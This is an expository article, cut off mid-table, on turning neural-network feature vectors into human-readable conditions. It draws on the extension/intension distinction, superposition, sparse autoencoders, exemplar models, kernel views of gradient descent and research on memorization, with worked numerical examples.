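# Translating neural network feature vectors into human-readable conditions

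## Listing instances versus stating conditions

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which are adjusted by training on many examples. For each input, the network computes long lists of other numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, look for patterns in those lists that occur with something recognisable, such as text in French or a picture of a dog's snout. Such a pattern works like a concept, in that some inputs produce it and others do not, but it has no name at first. Researchers usually find a name by running the network on many inputs, collecting those that produce the pattern most strongly, and looking for what they have in common.

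That procedure yields a list of instances. Someone reading the list generally wants a condition, a statement in words or logic that is true or false of any new input. Getting from the list to the condition is harder than it looks, for reasons philosophers worked out before neural networks existed.

### Extension and intension

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the condition that determines whether a thing belongs to that set. For "even number", the extension is 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the intension is divisibility by two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces the distinction from "comprehension" and "denotation" in the Port-Royal Logic, a seventeenth-century textbook, through John Stuart Mill and Gottlob Frege to Rudolf Carnap, who settled on the present terms.

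An extensional definition lists every member of a concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the example of defining "metro" by pointing to all the metro systems on earth. An intensional definition states a condition, which requires more basic concepts. An ostensive definition points at a few instances and leaves the listener to work out the rest.

People easily confuse ostensive with extensional definition. Yudkowsky (2008), in the essay *Extensions and Intensions*, counts pointing at a stop sign, a red shirt and some blood as an extensional definition of "red", and comments under the essay correct the term, since only the complete set of red things would qualify. The correction matters for networks. A list of the inputs that most excite some part of a network is ostensive, because nobody has run the network on everything. Yudkowsky's own example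 shows the risk: a listener who sees one tiger and hears the word may take it to mean "dangerous animal", "male tiger" or "yellow thing". (How learners get from a few cases to new ones is a separate question, which exemplar theories in psychology answer by comparison with remembered cases.)

Philosophers also judge definitions by their counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. Defining George Washington as "the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, because someone else could have held the office first. Defining water as H2O is adequate in both senses.

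### Two conditions with one extension

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagined a linguist who studies German by observing a single speaker, Karl. The linguist can point at things, note Karl's answers, and sort the things into those Karl calls "Hund", those he refuses to call "Hund" and those he leaves undecided. Two linguists who agree about every answer, even for everything in the world, can still write different dictionary entries, because more than one property, and possibly infinitely many, will apply to exactly the same things. In Carnap's example, one linguist translates "Pferd" as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". There are no unicorns, so no actual animal can show either of them wrong.

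Carnap held that one of the two dictionary entries is still wrong. On the opposing view, which he attributed to W. V. Quine, the lexicographer may choose any property that fits the extension, perhaps the simplest, and no fact makes the choice right or wrong. Carnap replied that the lexicographer can describe a unicorn to Karl, or show him a drawing, and ask whether he would call such a thing a Pferd. Karl's answer supports one entry over the other. Claims about intension are then ordinary empirical hypotheses, but testing them requires possible cases as well as actual ones. Carnap's formal theory accordingly treats an intension as a function that assigns an extension to each possible state of the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension in the actual state but different extensions in others.

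Strange cases also reveal vagueness that ordinary cases hide. Carnap observed that Karl would hardly ever hesitate over whether to call an animal now living "Mensch" (human being), but would hesitate over descriptions of creatures halfway between man and dog, or man and hawk, because he had never had a reason to decide. Similarly, a pattern in a network may well have a clear boundary on everyday data but an unclear one on inputs unlike any in that data.

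### Activations, neurons and feature vectors

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. Each slot in the list is a neuron, and the number in that slot for a given input is the neuron's activation. The whole list for an input x is a vector, h(x), which is a point in activation space, a space with one axis per neuron.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The alternative unit is the feature vector, a direction w in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. The vector w is a fixed list of numbers, one per neuron, and h is the list of an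 input's activations. The score w·h measures how strongly the input expresses the feature. It is calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of w and adding up the products. With two neurons and w = (0.8, 0.6), an input with activations (2, 1) scores 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, and an input with activations (0.5, 1) scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. A single neuron is the special case in which w has one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

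*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, points out that interpretability papers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property in the world that it tracks. The essay recommends calling the first the "vehicle" and the second the "content". In these terms, a feature vector is a vehicle, and the translator's job is to find its content.

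Directions can be more numerous than neurons. Superposition is the name for a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard model, in which the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here a₁ is the amount of feature 1 in the input, a₂ the amount of feature 2, and so on. A space with d axes has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Any further directions must overlap with some of these, so the score for one feature includes part of another, an effect called interference.

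Three features can be represented in a plane by directions of length one, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off of 0.6 classifies all three features correctly. If the first and second are both present, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same cut-off misses both. Packing features this way therefore works best when few are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the arrangement with a chain of inequalities, in which there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features.

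Researchers do not know the directions in advance, so they use a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find candidates. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a corresponding direction and adds the results, so that h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … . Training pushes the sum towards the original h while keeping the number of nonzero entries small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reconstruction requirement prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation. It also notes that no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. This is the problem of the horse and the unicorn again, and it arises before anyone has tried to describe a feature. Training produces a set of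 unnamed directions in arbitrary order.

In 2026, researchers disputed whether interpretability needs to use features other than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of language models give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for why the late layers of InceptionV1, an early image network, are hard to interpret, and that ordinary improvements in architecture make nearly all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a language model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases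 or fewer.

inneratom-ai (2026) disputes this in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. The share falls as models grow, but the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The dispute is about where the feature vector w should come from. In either case, someone still has to say what w stands for, which is about as hard for a neuron as for a learned direction.

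### The exemplar set, with a worked example

Write f(x) for the score of input x, so that f(x) = w·h(x), and choose a threshold η. The feature fires on x if its score exceeds η. The exemplar set collects the inputs on which it fires:

E = {x : f(x) > η}

The definition comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which applies it to single neurons in image networks. When E is taken over all possible inputs, it is the extension of the feature at threshold η. This set is extremely large for images, so the paper's method, MILAN, sets η at the 0.99 percentile of each neuron's activations and uses fifteen images per neuron.

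A threshold that admits one input in a hundred can capture at most a fifth of the instances of a concept that occurs in one input in twenty. Showing only fifteen pictures that make a neuron fire also leaves out the ones that don't. One neuron in the paper fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. Someone who saw only the pictures that made it fire might reasonably label it "grass", and would need to see grass without animals to discover the mistake.

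A numerical example is useful because the candidate conditions are exact. Suppose a researcher tests a feature on the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 16, and it fires on 2, 4, 8 and 16. The conditions "even", "power of two" and "not an odd prime" all fit these seven results, but they differ on some numbers the researcher has not tested.

More data of the same sort will not help, because under all three conditions the feature should fire on 32 and not on 11. Testing 6 is useful because it is even but not a power of two. If the feature fires on 6, "power of two" is ruled out, and the researcher can try 9 next to decide between "even" and "not an odd prime". If the feature does not fire on 6, "power of two" is the only one of the three conditions that still fits.

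How much the seven tests leave open is easy to count. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, thirteen remain untested, and each could go either way, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 possible extensions consistent with the results so far. Each further test halves that number. Most of the 8,192 have no short description, and a person who proposes "even" has already set them aside in favour of something simple. That is usually sensible. But the preference for simplicity comes from the person, and the seven results do nothing to support it. Nor do they choose between conditions that are about equally simple, as "even" and "power of two" are. Of the thirteen untested numbers, seven would separate those two: 1, 6, 10, 12, 14, 18 and 20. (The number 1 does so from the other side, since it is a power of two and odd.)

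### The weights as an intension

In one sense, the network already contains the feature's intension. Arbital's wiki entry *Intension vs. extension* applies these terms to AI. The intension of a concept in a program is the code or statistical pattern that runs to decide membership, and the extension is whatever it accepts. If a network sorts cat photos from other photos, its extension will include some cats, miss others, and include some things that are not cats. Its intension is the network itself, including the weights. This intension is exact and determines the answer in every case, including the number 6, but it is a chain of multiplications and additions too long for anyone to understand by reading it. Yudkowsky says the same of brains, where the real intension of a person's "tiger" is the neural pattern that recognises tigers, which is too large to put into words.

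Carnap described two ways, in principle, to find out how a thing is disposed to respond. One can test a car's acceleration by driving it, or study the engine and calculate the acceleration from physical laws. Physiology was not advanced enough to apply the second method to Karl, so Carnap imagined a robot with a known blueprint, whose investigator could calculate its response to any object or description, including unicorns. He judged this second method, structure analysis, more powerful because it can give a general answer, while observation covers one case at a time. An artificial network is close to Carnap's robot, since an investigator with the weights has the whole blueprint, but this blueprint has billions of numbers, a difficulty Carnap did not have to consider. Researchers who work from examples use his first method, and those who work from the weights or the vector use his second.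 Both aim to restate in human terms a procedure that already exists.

A restatement can give the same answers without following the same steps. In *A Logical Calculus of Meaning and Synonymy*, Moschovakis objects to Carnap's functions on related grounds. They make "there are infinitely many odd numbers" synonymous with "there are infinitely many prime numbers" merely because both are true in every possible state. Moschovakis instead treats the sense of an expression as an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two procedures for "even". The first counts a number as even if it is 0 or follows an odd number, and as odd if it follows an even one. The second doesn't use "odd" and counts a number as even if it is 0 or follows a number that is not even. The two procedures agree on every number. Similarly, a correct condition for a feature may match it on every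 possible input without describing how the network computes it. This omission doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict when the feature fires, but it does to someone who wants to repair the mechanism.

A human-readable restatement must be short and use vocabulary the reader already has. A long restatement is no improvement on the weights. Requiring shortness also guards against restatements that only list the exemplars, such as "2, 4, 8 or 16", which fits the seven results perfectly. Familiar vocabulary matters because a definition in unfamiliar terms only refers the reader to more terms that need defining. "Fires when direction 4,071 is active" has this problem, as does defining red as a colour and colour as a property.

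The condition must also be checkable on new cases, so that two people who apply it to the number 6, or to an unfamiliar photograph, reach the same answer without consulting the network. Machines can now do some of this checking. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen implements Carnap's thought experiment by giving a language model a definition and a description of an individual, and asking whether the individual fits the definition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, calling them "concisely describable" and "predictable". Shi and colleagues caution, however, that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

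### Objects and attributes in a table

In formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, converting between instances and conditions is entirely mechanical. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) relates this branch to the philosophical tradition. The method starts from a table of objects and their attributes. The table below uses the numbers from the worked example, with 6 added in the last row.

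| Number | Even | Power of two | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3, 5, 7 | no | no | yes |
| 4, 8, 16 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no |

A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes, where the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes. The set of objects is called the extent and the set of attributes the intent. These are the concept's extension and intension relative to the table.

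Without its last row, the table has seven numbers. Two of them, 4 and 8, share the attributes "even" and "power of two". The numbers with both attributes are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and these share no other attributes, so the set of numbers and the set of attributes form a complete pair. Starting from "even" alone gives the same pair, because all four even numbers are also powers of two. We therefore can't tell the two conditions apart using these seven numbers.

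Uncovering the row for 6 splits the concept into two. "Even" now applies to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16, which share only that attribute, while "power of two" still applies to 2, 4, 8 and 16, which share both. The more general concept has more objects and fewer attributes. This inverse relation holds throughout, and mathematicians call it a Galois connection. An intent gives necessary and sufficient conditions only for the objects in the table. For example, the table still implies that every power of two is even, which is true of the numbers in it but false of 1.

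Some sets of objects have the same intent as a larger set. Suppose a feature fires only on 2 and 6 in the table. Both are even, but so are 4, 8 and 16, so no combination of the three columns picks out exactly 2 and 6. Another column might do so, or the feature might have no simple condition at all, as Wittgenstein thought of "game".

Otsuka says that choosing the columns is the hard part in practice, because deciding which attributes are relevant, and which objects have them, takes ingenuity and knowledge of the domain. Early builders of expert systems got stuck on this step. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes both when the text concerns a password-cracking tool and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The two texts share almost no attributes in a table whose columns record subject matter, but adding a column for the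 word the model should produce next gives them one, because that word is "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

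## How a trained network can come to store instances

When a researcher finds no condition for a feature, the table of attributes may lack the right column. Or there may be no condition to find, because the network classifies a new input by how much it resembles training inputs. Psychologists developed an exact version of this idea to explain how people learn categories, and their formulas are close to some that describe trained networks.

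### Exemplar models in psychology

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a new item acts as a cue that retrieves similar examples from memory, and that the person answers with the category of the examples retrieved. Most theories of the 1970s held instead that people who learn a loosely defined category form some summary of it, such as a prototype, the average of its members. Those theories seemed to be supported by two findings. People classify a prototype they have never seen almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they studied, and over several days they forget the studied patterns faster than the prototype. Medin and Schaffer argued that memories of individual examples could explain both findings.

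The theory compares two items one dimension at a time. A match counts as 1 and a mismatch as a number s between 0 and 1, which is smaller the more the difference stands out. Multiplying these numbers gives the similarity of the two items. The probability that a person puts item x in category A is then:

P(A) = (summed similarity of x to the stored members of A) / (summed similarity of x to all stored items)

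Medin and Schaffer describe four studied items and a new one, a single small red triangle. The table gives the new item's similarity to each studied item if every mismatch counts as 0.5.

| Studied item | Category | Mismatches | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large red triangles | A | size, number | 0.25 |
| Two large red circles | A | form, size, number | 0.125 |
| One small blue circle | B | colour, form | 0.25 |
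| Two small red triangles | B | number | 0.5 |

The similarities add up to 0.375 for A and 0.75 for B, so the person answers B with probability 0.75/1.125, or two thirds. Most of the support for B comes from one close match. Multiplication generally gives close matches more weight. An item that differs from one stored example in one respect and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, while an item that differs from both in two respects has a total of only 0.5. Multiplication also lets a single difference outweigh many similarities, as when people don't classify a mannequin as a person even though it resembles one in most ways.

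Robert Nosofsky later restated the theory in terms of distance. In his generalized context model, as *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* sets it out, the distance between x and a stored item xᵢ is

d(x, xᵢ) = c · Σₖ αₖ |xₖ − xᵢₖ|

and their similarity is e^(−d). The difference on dimension k is 0 or 1, the attention weights αₖ add up to 1, and c controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Each mismatch multiplies the similarity by e^(−cαₖ), so the model reproduces the multiplication rule, a connection that *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* credits to a 1984 paper by Nosofsky. With four equally weighted dimensions, c ≈ 2.77 gives the 0.5 used above.

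Attention can change the answer while the memories stay the same. If the person ignores size and number, mismatches on those dimensions count as 1, so the totals become 1.5 for A and 1.25 for B, and A is now slightly more likely. If the person attends only to size and c is large, every small item goes to B, because both stored members of B are small and both stored members of A are large. The model still compares each new item with all four stored examples, but its answers match the rule "small items belong to B".

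In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer's theory fitted people's choices better than theories in which each dimension contributes its evidence independently, a class that includes prototype theory. Medin and Schaffer claimed only that people rely on examples when they make these judgements, which is what exemplar-based generalization means. They did not assume that memories are complete or accurate, or that people know nothing about categories as such.

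### Gradient descent as a sum over training examples

An exemplar model keeps its examples, whereas a finished network keeps only its weights. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that the difference is smaller than it looks. A kernel machine stores training examples x₁, x₂, … and computes its output for a new input x, the query, from

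y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here the kernel K measures similarity, and training sets the coefficients aᵢ and the constant b. An exemplar model computes the same kind of sum for a category, but without b or negative coefficients.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Write θⱼ for weight j and L for the loss. If the steps are extremely small, the weights move along a smooth path in time t:

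dθⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂θⱼ

The weights affect the loss only through the outputs on the training examples. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss falls as the output on example i rises. (If the loss is half the squared error, gᵢ is the target minus the current output.) The chain rule of calculus turns the last equation into

dθⱼ/dt = Σᵢ gᵢ · ∂y(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ

The output for a query x also changes only because the weights do, so its rate of change is

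dy(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂y(x)/∂θⱼ · dθⱼ/dt

Substituting one equation into the other and grouping the terms by training example gives

dy(x)/dt = Σᵢ gᵢ · Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂y(x)/∂θⱼ · ∂y(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ

The quantity Kₜ is the tangent kernel. It is large when the same changes to the weights would raise the outputs for both x and xᵢ, so correcting an error on xᵢ also moves the output for x. Adding up these movements over the whole of training, from an initial output y₀(x), gives

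y(x) = y₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ gᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

The last step defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of Kₜ over training, then multiplies and divides each term by it:

y(x) = y₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where aᵢ = ∫ gᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

This looks like a kernel machine. The coefficient aᵢ is an average of the corrections gᵢ, weighted towards the moments when x and xᵢ were most alike.

A network with a single weight θ illustrates the result. Its output is θx, θ starts at 0, and the network is trained on one example, with input 2 and target 6. Training ends with θ = 3, so a query of 5 gives 15. The sum over examples gives the same output. The correction g starts at 6 and decays to zero, totaling 1.5 over training. The tangent kernel between 5 and 2 is 5 × 2 = 10 throughout, so the sum is 1.5 × 10 = 15.

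Domingos concluded that a network's weights are a "superposition of the training examples", meaning a sum of the gradients each example contributed. This differs from the superposition of features. Running the network therefore amounts to matching the query with every training example at once. Domingos used this to explain why networks often seem to replay whole training instances, and why their performance can drop quickly as inputs move away from the training data. He also thought it cast doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations.

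### Objections to the kernel interpretation

Unlike the coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine, those in Domingos's formula depend on the query x, because the average that defines aᵢ is weighted by Kₜ(x, xᵢ). The constant b also becomes a function of the query, y₀(x). Domingos acknowledges this dependence in a remark after the proof, but it weakens the result considerably. If coefficients may depend on the query without restriction, any function can be written in this form by setting a₁ to y(x)/K(x, x₁), wherever that kernel isn't zero, and the other coefficients to zero. The theorem is therefore informative only because of the particular coefficients that training produces.

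Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found those coefficients hard to interpret and preferred to stop the derivation one line earlier, at the integral of gᵢKₜ, where the corrections vary over time but not with the query. They interpret the output's rate of change at each moment of training as exactly a kernel machine, and the finished network as an accumulation of many different kernel machines.

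Courtois and colleagues also extended the theorem to steps of finite size, but this adds an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. In one of their experiments, training took 10,000 steps of size 0.01. The squares add up to 1, so the bound alone does not guarantee a small error. They could not derive a similar result for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

A more basic difficulty is that a sum over examples and a set of learned weights can be two ways of writing the same function. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, show this for linear models, which compute a weighted sum of fixed features φ₁(x), φ₂(x), … of the input. Once someone has fitted the weights, they can throw the training data away. Alternatively, if there are at least as many features as training examples, they can throw the weights away, keep the data, and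 predict by comparing each query with every example through the kernel

k(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ φⱼ(x)φⱼ(xᵢ)

The predictions are identical. Whether the model "remembers" its examples therefore depends on which version someone chooses to run.

Much then depends on which inputs the kernel treats as similar. Suppose a kernel machine stores the seven numbers from the earlier worked example, with the label +1 for 2, 4, 8 and 16, because the feature fires on them, and −1 for 3, 5 and 7. It classifies 6 by multiplying each label by that number's similarity to 6 and averaging the results. If two numbers have similarity +1 when both are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise, then 6 scores +1 and the feature should fire. If similarity is instead +1 when both numbers are powers of two or neither is, and −1 otherwise, then 6 scores −1. Machines with these two kernels store the same seven examples and generalize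 by similarity, but one follows the rule "even" on every whole number and the other follows "power of two".

Such a kernel could come from training. The gradients that serve as a network's features change with its weights, which depend on the data, although Domingos called the features predefined because the architecture determines the function whose gradients are taken. Roberts and Yaida show that the tangent kernel stays fixed only in the limit of infinite width. In networks of finite width, it changes during training by an amount that grows with the ratio of depth to width, and they treat this change as the basic form of representation learning. A path kernel therefore includes whatever the network learned about which inputs are alike.

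The experiments by Courtois and colleagues are evidence on both sides. They trained a U-Net, a type of image network, to fill in 10,000 outlines of connected shapes. A simple algorithm does this perfectly by moving along each row of pixels, counting the outline pixels passed so far, and filling wherever the count is odd. The network's filled shapes overlapped almost completely with the correct ones (99.8% intersection over union), and it handled some tricky new outlines. But on a much more convoluted shape the overlap fell to 51%, so it had evidently not learned the algorithm. Courtois and colleagues treat this as support for Domingos.

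Other networks in the same paper learned an exact procedure. In one task, a network had to decide whether the middle of a 64-position sequence lay between two marked positions. A small network trained on 1,024 sequences answered correctly on all 2,016 possible ones. For a harder task, a one-dimensional version of shape filling, Courtois and colleagues built an architecture that could represent the counting algorithm. Versions narrower than four times the minimum width never learned the algorithm unless training began very close to it. Wider versions learned it without that help, and after training on sequences with ten marks they made errors of only about one in ten million on sequences with twenty. This result no longer held after small changes to the architecture.

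These successes are evidence against the idea that the theorem explains the U-Net's failure. The 64-position network learned by plain gradient descent on the full dataset, the setting the theorem describes, and it solved its task exactly. The U-Net used a more complicated optimizer that the paper's version of the theorem does not cover. A function that training builds up as a sum over examples may or may not follow a rule.

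### Data points and features in a toy network

Asking which directions a network actually uses gives more specific evidence. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied this in a network small enough to draw. Its inputs are lists of 10,000 numbers, each representing one feature. Each number is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so an average input has ten active features. The researchers rescaled every input to length 1. The network compresses an input x to a point h in a plane and then tries to reconstruct it:

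h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W has one column for each feature, which gives that feature's direction in the plane. The network cannot represent all 10,000 features in two dimensions, so training determines what it represents. Henighan and colleagues varied the number of training inputs, T, and trained each network for 50,000 steps on its full dataset.

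With small datasets, the feature directions look disordered when plotted, but the points h for the training inputs form a regular polygon with T corners, one for each input. Each training input has its own direction, as if "being training input 3" were a feature. With large datasets, five of the 10,000 features form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the rest. Henighan and colleagues call these two kinds of direction data-point features and generalizing features. At intermediate dataset sizes, the plots are messy, and error on new inputs rises before it falls, a pattern known as double descent.

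The researchers measured the change with a quantity they call dimensionality, which is roughly the share of a dimension that a data point has to itself:

D = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of hᵢ. For T points evenly spaced on a circle, D is 2/T, so each of five points gets two fifths of a dimension. With small datasets, the training inputs had this value. With large datasets, only the five features that formed a pentagon had a large share of a dimension.

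Adam Jermyn replicated the main experiment and found the same three regimes, but at different training set sizes. Generalizing features appeared at 20,000 training inputs, compared with 5,000 in the original, and the messy regime began at about 100 inputs instead of about 700. In that regime, the error on new inputs reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each active ten times as often, and still found double descent.

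Jermyn also asked what determines when generalizing features appear. Changing how often features occur moved the transition, and networks with very different frequencies all switched once each feature had occurred about ten times in the dataset. The curves lined up less well in networks with more hidden dimensions. This result fits the idea that a network needs examples of a feature in several combinations before it can separate the feature from its companions. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not move the transition, which is evidence against the idea that the transition happens when this penalty makes it impossible to fit any more data points.

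Repeating a training input can make the network memorize it even when the dataset is large. Jermyn's estimate compares two benefits. If there are N features, each active with probability p and with typical size A, then learning one feature improves the loss on about Tp inputs, for a total benefit of ATp. A single input contains about Np active features, so memorizing an input that occurs R times is worth about RNAp. Memorizing wins when

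R > T/N

The probability p cancels, so the threshold should not depend on how rare the features are. In the experiments, the threshold was close to R = 0.4 T/N when T/N was large, but networks needed more than T/N repeats when T/N was smaller. With 10,000 features and a million inputs, 0.4 T/N is 40 repeats. In one network trained on 30,000 inputs, an input that appeared five times replaced one of the five generalizing features. When more than five inputs were repeated, five of them filled the plane and no generalizing features remained.

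A later note by three of the researchers, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), attributes the messy regime to a failure of optimization, which is difficult in so few dimensions. After trying a range of learning rates, they found that memorizing gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 inputs, where each feature has occurred some 500 times. The figure of ten occurrences therefore shows when one training procedure switched, well before generalizing features became the better way to fit the training data.

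The note also reports that the better-trained networks can give each input its own direction when there are up to about 1,000 inputs, because hardly any two share an active feature. With more inputs, overlaps make exact memorization impossible, and the networks give a direction to each group of inputs with features in common. This direction is closer to a prototype than to an exemplar, and what the group's members share might serve as its condition.

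These results come from a network with two hidden dimensions and artificial data. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, tried a similar measurement on a network with 512 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. Most training images had about the same dimensionality, but a few had almost a hundred times as much, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah suggested that the network may have memorized them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

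### Why accurate networks may need to memorize rare cases

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2020) argued that even the most accurate possible learner would memorize odd examples. If networks do memorize them, then, this may not be a defect that better training would remove. Feldman starts from long-tailed data, in which a few types of case are common and a great many are rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many of robins seen from the side and very few of any one rare species in an unusual pose.

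Feldman defines memorization by comparing two training runs. A learner memorizes example i to the degree that including it in training raises the chance of a correct answer on it:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

An example scores near 0 if the learner would get it right anyway, and near 1 if the learner gets it right only after seeing the answer.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, half of all data comes from 5,000 rare types that each have a frequency of one in 10,000, and knowing one type's label doesn't help predict another's. About 37% of the rare types, or 1,840, will then occur exactly once in the dataset. A learner that treats these single examples as noise and doesn't fit them will mislabel all future examples of those types except for a few lucky guesses. The 1,840 types make up 18.4% of future data, so not fitting them lowers accuracy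 by up to 18.4 percentage points.

Fitting some single examples gains almost nothing. There might also be ten million types with a frequency of one in a hundred million, about 1,000 of which would turn up in the dataset. Fitting all of these would improve accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point. But a learner cannot tell from a single example whether its type is this rare or more common, so the best policy is to fit both kinds. By Feldman's theorem, not fitting an example seen once raises the expected error by the expected frequency of its type, given that it appeared once. In long-tailed data this is around one over the size of the dataset, so each omission adds little error, but there may be thousands of them.

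Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for this effect in image networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of standard datasets to estimate how strongly each example was memorized. Removing the memorized examples from training reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number of randomly chosen examples. For some new images, a correct answer depended on one particular training image, which usually looked similar.

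In the toy network, memorizing did not help with new inputs, because each input was a random combination of features that would almost never occur again. In Feldman's setting, rare types do recur, so remembering one member helps with the next. His argument also depends on rare labels being unpredictable from the rest of the data. For example, a network that has learned to recognize even numbers does not have to memorize whether a number it saw only once is even.

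### Storing, comparing and describing

Discussions of memorization often conflate three claims, none of which implies the others: that a network stores individual examples, that it judges new inputs by similarity, and that only a list of examples can describe what it has learned.

A lookup table stores examples without generalizing. Henighan and colleagues mention a naive way for a language model to memorize text, in which one neuron detects each memorized sequence and triggers its continuation. Such a model could reproduce a whole poem but couldn't continue it if one word were changed.

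Generalizing by similarity does not require stored examples either. Prototype and exemplar models both compare a new item with something in memory, as *Capturing human categorization of natural images* points out, but a prototype model keeps only the average of each category. In the example of the coloured shapes, the single small red triangle is 2.5 mismatches from the average of A and 1.5 from the average of B. With s = 0.5, the similarities are about 0.18 and 0.35, and the probability of B is again exactly two thirds, so we cannot tell from that answer whether the person remembers four items or two averages. The network with one weight keeps even less. It would also have ended with θ = 3 if its training example had been 1 with target 3, so we cannot tell from the weight which example was used. Writing the network's output as a sum over examples therefore requires its training history as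 well as the finished network.

Whether a short condition exists for a feature depends on which inputs the feature covers, not on how the network computes it. The exemplar model that attends only to size stores four items, yet "small" completely describes its category B. An untrained network with random weights has stored no examples, but a direction picked from it may still have no short description.

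In the toy network with little data, the three claims probably all hold. If W stores only the memorized points, and these share no features, a new input x is mapped to Σᵢ (xᵢ · x)hᵢ, a mixture of the stored points weighted by their similarity to x. The direction for training input 3 responds to whatever overlaps with that input. Since the input is just a few random active features, the shortest way to describe what the direction represents is to show the input itself.

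## When networks learn a rule instead

A rule and a set of stored examples often give the same answers, so only inputs for which their answers differ can show which a network follows. Psychologists construct such inputs to study how people categorize. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts this method to machine learning. The test uses only a model's answers, so it can compare models with very different internal structures.

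### The partial-exposure test

Each stimulus has two features, and only one determines the label. In the paper's illustration, green objects are "dax" and purple objects are "fep", whatever their shape. The learner sees three of the four combinations of colour and shape, then has to label the fourth. In the table, A and B are the two colours, and X and W are the two shapes.

| Combination | Stimulus | Label |
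|---|---|---|
| AX | purple circle | fep |
| AW | purple diamond | fep |
| BW | green diamond | dax |
| BX | green circle | held out |

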